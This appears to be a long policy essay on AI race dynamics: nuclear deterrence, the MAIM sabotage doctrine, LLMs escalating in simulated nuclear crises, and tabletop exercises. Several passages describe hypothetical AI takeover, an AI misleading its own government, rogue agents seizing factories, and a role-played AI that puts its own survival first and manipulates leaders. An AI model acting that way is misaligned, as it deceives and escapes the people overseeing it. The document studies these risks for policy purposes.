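The defender could respond too, by adding decoys or moving its submarines. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't hunt them. But these countermeasures take time, and Pruet and colleagues' example is worrying because a submarine fleet takes decades to replace. Fearon's argument is strongest if countries notice the danger several years before their submarines become vulnerable.

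Missile defence faces a similar problem. A defender has to stop nearly every missile, while an attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. In *AI 2027*, both countries develop better interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to intercept. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could use other methods, such as hiding small nuclear devices in an enemy's cities. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

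An AI might instead attack the systems leaders use to order a nuclear strike. Governments can disconnect these systems from other networks and protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful hack would probably disable the systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

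These are good reasons to doubt that one country's AI could safely disarm another country. But they don't address the story's race ending, where deterrence fails because each government's own AI turns against it. Submarines can't deter that AI because it advises the people who command them. Fearon accepts that his argument would fail against an AI capable of highly effective mind control, and he says he has no considered view on the threat from AIs with their own goals.

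Even if he is right about the weapons, a war could still start. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a mistaken fear could create the motive for attack that Katzke and Futerman described. Pruet and colleagues expect that motive to be weak if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, and strong if the weaker country expects them to arrive suddenly.

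In their essays, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing down would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps has a point about uncertainty, but her argument seems to depend mostly on openness. With inspections, each side could also learn what the other was doing during a slowdown, and there would be more time to respond.

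### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can test the models that armed forces might already consult, though they can't show how a superintelligence would behave in a war. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models make decisions for invented countries, with actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. All the models escalated to some extent. Most of their actions were peaceful, but they occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones, with no reliable pattern. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

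Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Some games had a deadline, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

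The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 started one twice, but only because accidents made its moves more severe. In 95% of the games, both players used nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and displays. King's College London (2026), in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, described this as threatening nuclear strikes, which overstates the mildest signals.

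GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, calling the attack "strictly limited to military targets". This is worrying for an AI race because a country that expects its rival to pull permanently ahead also faces something like a deadline. But the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

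The models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose one of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

The game probably encouraged some of this. Payne asked the models to play rival leaders, one of whom had a risk-tolerant style, and each game ended with a winner. A model playing a reckless leader may be playing the role well, and it could give a real government very different advice.

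Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which real country was making the decision. Eight models chose from fixed lists of actions and answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and to actually use them in less than 2%.

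GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and it used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of single answers. Part of the difference arises because a model has many chances to escalate during a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the role-playing, the deadlines and an opponent that also escalates. Neither figure is a general measure of how dangerous the model is.

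The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. The language of the prompt can also affect the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

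None of these experiments tests the central military event in *AI 2027*, in which an AI deliberately misleads its own government about an enemy. They suggest that a government could get bad advice even from an AI with no secret plan. An official who consulted a model once might see a recommendation to threaten nuclear war without knowing that the same model would have advised against it if asked again.

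The answers about arms control are more relevant to a slowdown. Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM, a Chinese model, refused in 72% of responses and Gemini in 69%, while GPT-5.2 chose to cooperate in 56%. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Some of the refusals may therefore be due to the lack of a conditional option. Real negotiators would spend most of their time working out those conditions.

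## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by sabotage

In *AI 2027*, the American government uses cyberattacks to hold back China's AI project while its own races ahead. A month before that story appeared, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed using such attacks for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no state would dare to seek dominance through AI openly if every state expected its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

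"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

A rival that builds superintelligence could use it to overpower everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could overpower everyone. Either outcome would endanger a state's survival, so its government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence without working out which is more likely. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that even the rival's allies would worry about a loss of control.

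The main target of deterrence in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on the next generation of AI. This is the process behind an intelligence explosion. Research in which AI only assists people doesn't count.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this standoff, and they want governments to strengthen it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, Delaney treats these as separate claims. States might sabotage one another's projects even if the result was a disaster, or hold back even if sabotage would have made everyone safer.

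### From spying to missile strikes

A state would begin at the bottom of an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions, by spying to learn how far its rival has got. Next come covert operations that spoil a training run, cyberattacks on data centres, and finally physical attacks on them or their power supply. Delaney extends the ladder to nuclear weapons, which a state could explode high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a country. With each step, the state warns its rival that a worse one may follow and leaves some time to negotiate.

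The lower rungs are close to what states already do. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Missile strikes on another country's private companies would be a much bigger departure, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

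Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend several measures to keep the standoff stable:

- Governments should tell one another which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond.
- They should develop ways to disable a project with little violence, especially cyberattacks.
- Companies should build data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.
- States should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for preparation for a bid.
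- Inspections, partly carried out by AI, should help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer products.

By these standards, DeepCent's site in *AI 2027* is about the worst possible choice, because China builds it at a nuclear power plant.

The advice against fortification also conflicts with the American plans for a national project. Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris want security so tight that China can't get in. Under MAIM, a project that rivals can't see into or damage is a threat, so some weakness in its security is useful. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not aim for the highest standard of cybersecurity. But a spy who can watch a project can probably steal from it too. A country that is behind and steals the leader's model might then have a chance to win, which would give it less reason to stop the race.

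American AI might also be hard to keep vulnerable on purpose. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it is large, contains a lot of duplication and belongs mainly to private companies.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Sabotage of AI (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
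| When would it act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival gains a decisive advantage |
| What would set it off? | An event that is hard to miss | A judgement about how far research has got |
| Must it know who attacked? | Yes, to retaliate against the right country | No |
| Does the threat survive a first strike? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Probably, but it may not survive a successful bid |
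| How long must it last? | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can agree on verification |

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's comparison to nuclear deterrence is backwards. He says the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

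Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reply that critics are judging it as if it depended on retaliation. A failed training run can deter a government even if it never learns who was responsible, since the government loses the project either way.

That is a good answer about attribution, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. A submarine can retaliate a day or a month after an attack. A state that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival's AI is good enough to block it, so the state will be most tempted to act just before that point, and it can't be sure when that will be.

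Jason Ross Arnold's critical essay in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), raises the further danger that each state might decide to attack first because it thinks its rival is about to attack its AI project. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this criticism and his reply.) The case for striking first is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles the enemy would have used, but a strike on a data centre leaves the enemy's hackers and missiles intact. It therefore doesn't protect the attacker's own data centres and may well provoke an attack on them. A state would strike first mainly because it fears falling behind.

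### How likely sabotage has to be

A small calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the quantities in it. Suppose a state considers a bid for dominance. It gains G if the bid succeeds and loses C if rivals stop it. The chance that rivals both detect the bid and stop it in time is q. The bid is then worth

(1 − q)G − qC,

which is negative when q is greater than G/(G + C).

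If the gain and the loss are equal, the threat works when q is above 0.5. If the gain is nine times the loss, q has to be above 0.9. Detection and sabotage must both succeed, so a 90% chance of each gives a q of only 0.81. For q to reach 0.9, each would need about a 95% chance of success.

The main difficulty with deterring a state from a very large prize is that rivals have to stop almost every bid. If dominance is worth 99 times what the state would lose from a failed bid, they have to stop more than 99% of bids. A larger prize makes rivals more determined to stop a bid, because they would lose more if it succeeded, but they still can't sabotage a project that their spies have missed.

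A larger penalty would lower the threshold. If a failed bid also risked war, C might be four times G, and the threshold would be 0.2. But a threat to start a war over a training run is harder to believe, so q would probably fall too.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published in the same month as the original paper. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and risk the attack.

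The calculation above left this out by assuming that a state gets nothing and loses nothing if it doesn't bid. Let A be the value of holding back. The threat now works when q is greater than (G − A)/(G + C). With G = 9 and C = 1, the result depends heavily on A:

| What holding back means for the state | A | Chance of being stopped needed to deter a bid |
|---|---|---|
| It loses as much as it would from sabotage | −1 | No chance is high enough |
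| It keeps its present position | 0 | Above 0.9 |
| It gets a good share of the benefits of slower progress | 4 | Above 0.5 |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr are right if rivals demand a complete halt. But Hendrycks and Khoja want only to steer states away from the riskiest methods, above all recursion. A state that gave those up could still develop and sell AI. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because a state that has to protect its project from attack has less money and time for research.

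The value of the prize also depends on the risk of losing control of the AI. Suppose dominance is worth 9, but there is an even chance that the AI escapes and the state loses 7 instead. A bid that nobody stops is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 7 = 1, and with C = 1 and A = 0 the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Good evidence that an AI might escape could therefore strengthen deterrence as much as far better spying would. Deterring a government that thinks control is easy will take a much stronger threat.

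### Seeing how far a rival has got

AI Frontiers published four reasons to doubt that states could judge a rival's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leave no visible trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it developed for far less than American companies spent on theirs. Progress may also come in bursts, and the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying on rivals could itself cause a crisis, especially if each state spreads false information about its own progress.

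Errors in either direction would be dangerous. A government might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistake that for one. False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their jobs. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rival is making a bid in 10 out of 100 worrying situations. Analysts recognise 9 of the 10, but they also raise the alarm in 18 of the other 90. Two thirds of their alarms are then false, so a government that sabotaged a project after every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless one.

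Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposals at least give states a reason to allow inspections. They also note that security at most AI labs is very lax. Delaney adds that AI progress has been fairly steady, so a sudden leap would be surprising.

China can see into American AI projects more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones. American companies have been relatively easy to infiltrate, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. This helps MAIM if the United States is ahead, because China is then the state that has to monitor its rival. The imbalance would be a much bigger problem if a covert Chinese project took the lead.

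### Deciding when to act

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide how much progress was too much. Delaney describes how a leader could avoid a clear provocation by adding a little compute at a time and making each training run slightly larger. Recursion is a better threshold than "AGI", but it is still vague. A company could go from having AI do half of its research to nearly all of it without making any single decision that a spy could report.

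Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and still nobody has taken down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a mild act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

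That seems right about vague threats in general, but the example is an easy one. Both sides would notice a blackout, even if they disagreed about how to respond. With AI research, they could disagree about whether anything had happened. A leader might read an early act of sabotage as ordinary hostility and carry on.

There might also be too little time for sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, about seven months pass between the first AI that is better at research than any human and the first superintelligence. That would be enough time for sabotage, but not for a long argument about what the spies had found. If waiting for recursion turned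 out to leave too little time, Hendrycks and Khoja would draw an earlier line and enforce it with inspections. That would also forbid more research that is useful and fairly safe, which would make holding back less attractive.

### Data centres that are hard to destroy

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country in the lead could also move its data centres underground or spread a training run over many sites.

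Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be difficult to bury. The supply chains for advanced chips are fragile too. Protecting all of this would take years and slow the leader down. Harris and Harris found that a cheap attack could disable a large data centre, which supports this argument, although some protections are simple.

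A saboteur may only have to cause a delay, so neither side needs to be completely right. A six-month delay would put a project with a two-month lead behind its rival, but would hardly matter to one with a three-year lead. Sabotage is therefore most useful when the race is close, which is also when it is least clear that the leader could have dominated anyone. Peter Wildeford and Delaney raised this problem in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that the United States and China were probably only months apart, so it was doubtful that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI systems improve AI, could turn a small lead into a very large one.

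Delaying a rival's AI can also make the saboteur look like the aggressor. If China set American AI back by six months and kept developing its own, American leaders would see the sabotage as an attempt to win. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to accept a slowdown if China slowed down too. The two countries would then be negotiating a treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. *AI 2040* proposes such a treaty, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy the other's data centres.

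### Whether the threat would cause a war

In their commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr). Each state would watch the other's research with near-paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states would have reasons to attack in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps make an attack less likely to escalate. They also deny that MAIM is coercive. In their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself.

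The first reply is only partly convincing. Governments would certainly spy and worry without MAIM, but a public doctrine that calls sabotage legitimate, together with data centres that companies have deliberately left exposed, could make leaders more willing to attack. There is no evidence from which to estimate how a race with this doctrine would differ from one without it. The second reply depends on knowing who is seeking dominance, but two states that are each trying to keep up could both sincerely call their attacks self-defence.

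Delaney gives rough probabilities for the whole argument, with the United States in the lead:

- There is a 70% chance that China comes to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happen, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, a substantial figure from someone who had helped write one of the main criticisms. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay alone would be about 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. Neither figure really covers the outcome that Hendrycks and his colleagues hope for, in which the United States expects an attack and so never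 provokes one.

Whether a 25% chance is good news depends on what happens in the other cases. Delaney suggests comparing a war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that nobody interrupts. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of escalation to get one, but people who expect alignment to be manageable and nuclear war to be catastrophic should want to avoid these threats altogether.

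### When states attack to stay ahead

MAIM is a form of preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be in a worse position later. A preemptive attack, strictly speaking, responds to an attack that the enemy is about to make. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually isn't.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when AI might lead to preventive attacks. They consider how large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, whether force would prevent it, what they would lose by using force, and whether they think a conflict is coming anyway. According to a passage quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive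 military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first.

These conditions help explain why Iran is a poor precedent for a conflict between the United States and China. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A mistake between nuclear powers can do enormous damage, but the prospect of disaster doesn't always prevent a war. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders were so desperate about their position that they started a war that proved disastrous. He thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way.

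Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, reaches the same two conclusions. A plausible reason for the second is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and know exactly what it stood to lose, while the laggard would still be guessing. This raises a problem for MAIM, which relies on the laggard to restrain the leader. If the leader is the likelier attacker, the ability to sabotage AI projects may mostly help the leader.

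RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI can do might make leaders desperate to act. Uncertainty might also discourage them from taking a huge risk over a danger they can't see clearly.

Government advisers face a dilemma because MAIM works only if leaders believe that superintelligence could give a rival total dominance, and that belief is also the one most likely to make them start a war. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that the findings complicate the case for informing policymakers. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid exaggerating the military power of AGI. He doubts that the American government could manage this, because companies that want investment have good reasons to exaggerate it.

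### Plans for strikes and plans to survive them

In 2026, some of this discussion moved from theory towards military planning. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published that August, recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to explore when and how the United States might block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that American agencies should start to assess what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres, and should also consider the risk of a general war.

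This is useful preparation if it shows officials how little they would know before an attack. It also departs from MAIM, which requires deterrence to be mutual because one-sided deterrence would just be one country's way of winning. CNAS focuses on stopping China and doesn't recommend accepting a similar Chinese veto over American projects.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks make strikes on data centres easier to imagine, but Iran wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence project, and it didn't attack sites in the United States.

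RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives little reason to expect restraint from sabotage alone. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or possible first strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Both countries keep sabotaging each other in this model, whereas MAIM depends on a threat that they rarely have to carry out.

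Other researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage harder. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and each spreads out and protects its own data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks neither country will face a single moment at which it must attack or submit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it.

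If Mazarr is right about the pace, resilience looks safer than threats of sabotage. Resilience would be much less attractive in a fast intelligence explosion, because well-protected data centres would also protect a reckless project from the only people outside the country who might stop it.

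## Tabletop exercises in which people play the race

Supporters and critics of sabotage both have to guess how leaders would respond to a rival's moves. In a tabletop exercise, players choose the responses. Each takes a role, such as a president, a company or an AI, and the game runs in timed turns that stand for days, months or years. Players usually lack some important fact, such as the AI's goals or who is behind an attack. A referee describes the situation, hears the players' plans and decides what happens.

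### A chip ban in Paris

In Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips.

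The American players tried to slow their rival without slowing themselves, which made war more likely in the game. They chose the chip ban, but the moderator decided its effect, so the session is not evidence of how China would really respond. It is weak evidence that people in the American role turn to chip controls early.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on the experience of the facilitators who ran 43 games. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts that they would hold. Good outcomes almost always required players to coordinate despite strong reasons to compete. The best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and only then signing treaties with strong verification. Leaders in *AI 2027* don't have years to build trust, because China first raises arms control less than a year before superintelligence.

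Facilitators' experience of the 43 games helps identify what kept happening, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of racing or cooperation. A dramatic betrayal is easier to remember than an agreement that held without incident.

### When the country in front wants a pause

The exercise that informed *AI 2027* is longer and has someone play the AI. The AI Futures Project offers to run it for outside groups. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. It had about a dozen players, whose roles included an American president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a session can take more than six hours.

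A dice roll at the start sets the AI's values. The other players don't see the roll and have to decide how far to trust the AI. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it had to choose its own survival over the good of humanity if the two conflicted.

AI in this exercise improves at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, so a session can only explore what people might do if that speed is realistic, not test whether it is. Earlier sessions shaped the *AI 2027* story, so a later session that ends the same way is not independent support for it.

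Two versions of the exercise come closer to testing who can bring about a slowdown. In one, based on the plan in *AI 2040*, the American leadership was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

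A participant in both games attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When the United States proposed the pause, China couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk.

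This matches *AI 2027*, in which China keeps asking for a pause and the United States keeps refusing. It is also encouraging, because it suggests that a leading country that wants a pause may find its rival easy to persuade. But wanting a pause was part of the role the organisers gave the American leadership. The players explored whether such a government could get a deal, and we still don't know what would make a real government want one.

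Two sessions are also too few to isolate the effect of who was worried, because the AI's goals were drawn at random each time. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to build more chips or find allies. It may have failed more because the game started late than because it was behind.

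In the "Optimal China" game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's AI compute. This slowed AI, as supporters of MAIM might expect, but it also made Taiwan's chip factories far more important. Suppose Taiwan produces 3% of the world's pre-strike compute each month and the strikes destroy 80% of the total. One month of production would then equal 15% of the remaining compute, and a year of production would replace almost half of the loss. A slowdown achieved by bombing data centres would therefore depend on who controlled the factories afterwards.

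The players never got clear evidence that their AI was dangerous. It wanted power but also had some ethical limits, and the American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour that it would have avoided anyway. A government that slows down only after a failed safety test might act too late.

The AI's strength in the game depends heavily on the people running it. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would have better plans than a human player. But AIs in these games can gain power by advising the leaders on every side and exploiting their disagreements, and the person who took part in both versions wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

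### Officials who don't know who attacked them

RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on a single government in a sudden crisis. They use a method called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND had already applied the method to nuclear proliferation before it ran an exercise about attacks on information systems six times in 1995.

The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. After the players discuss the crisis and recommend a response, a second turn makes the crisis worse or takes it in an unexpected direction.

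Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four runs of one such crisis. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. What the players wanted to do about China depended on whom they suspected:

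| Suspected attacker | Preferred policy towards China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Try to bring China into a broad international coalition |
| An AI that nobody controls | Cooperate at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading |

The players considered these policies incompatible. A government can't easily mobilise against China around Taiwan and ask for deep cooperation at the same time.

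In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. All four groups then said that cooperation with China was vital, and that a private channel to Beijing, set up before the crisis, would help. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the two governments might not be able to trust the channel when they needed it.

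Players who had considered a confrontation with China came to agree on cooperation, but the organisers had told them who was responsible. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide from suspicious clues that its members can interpret differently. A real government that wrongly blamed China in the first week might have sent forces towards Taiwan by the second, and China would have little reason to believe the government's new explanation.

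Players wanted to cooperate on containing the rogue agents, which is a much narrower goal than slowing frontier development. In every group, at least some players wanted plans to develop AI quickly for cyberdefence. So even if an accident convinces people that AI is dangerous, they may still want more of it. Anyone who expects a disaster to bring about a slowdown has to explain why governments wouldn't build better defensive AI instead.

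*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which the crisis is closer to a race. Players first hear that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

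Players often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American AI, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

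Some people in the American role were therefore willing to make concessions while an American company still appeared to be ahead. No official in *AI 2027* manages to turn that position into policy. But players in RAND's game didn't have to get a deal through Congress or persuade a Chinese team to accept it.

The players' view of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying because a government might discover through those procedures that the advantage was smaller than it feared.

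### Trouble checking companies at home

In RAND's exercises, governments struggled to check companies in their own countries, whereas most discussion of verification is about whether one country can check another. Players in the moonshot crisis had to judge both whether the American company really had AGI and whether China's 12-month schedule was plausible.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found the same weakness when senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in sessions of 15 to 20 people. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting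 against the company would also have meant admitting that they had backed the wrong project.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits and open weights, which anyone can download. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem, and the ministers needed other countries to act too, but international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. A government that slowed its own leading company could face the same problem if equally capable models were freely available elsewhere.

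These officials would have found it hard to negotiate a slowdown even with a trustworthy rival. Inspectors can count chips without understanding what a model does, but a limit on dangerous capabilities requires someone who can measure them. The officials couldn't measure them even in the models of a company their own government had funded.

### How much weight the results can bear

There have been few runs, and the players are not a random sample of people who might hold power. In the cyberattack exercise, current or former American officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in one run. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. RAND looked for officials who worked on matters related to AI or had shown an interest in it, and these officials may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

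Agreement among four groups is also limited evidence. If groups like these reached a particular conclusion half the time, all four would reach it about 6% of the time. RAND has run some of its other scenarios more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total across all its scenarios in the hundreds. More runs reduce the role of chance, but they don't correct an unrealistic assumption that every run shares.

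Referees add assumptions of their own. One participant in an AI Futures exercise wanted to trust that the game would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that its responses depended on the quick rulings a busy game master had time to make. Players also face no real consequences, which makes it easier both to propose a pause, since no voter will punish them, and to threaten a war, since nobody will die. It isn't clear which way this distorts the results.

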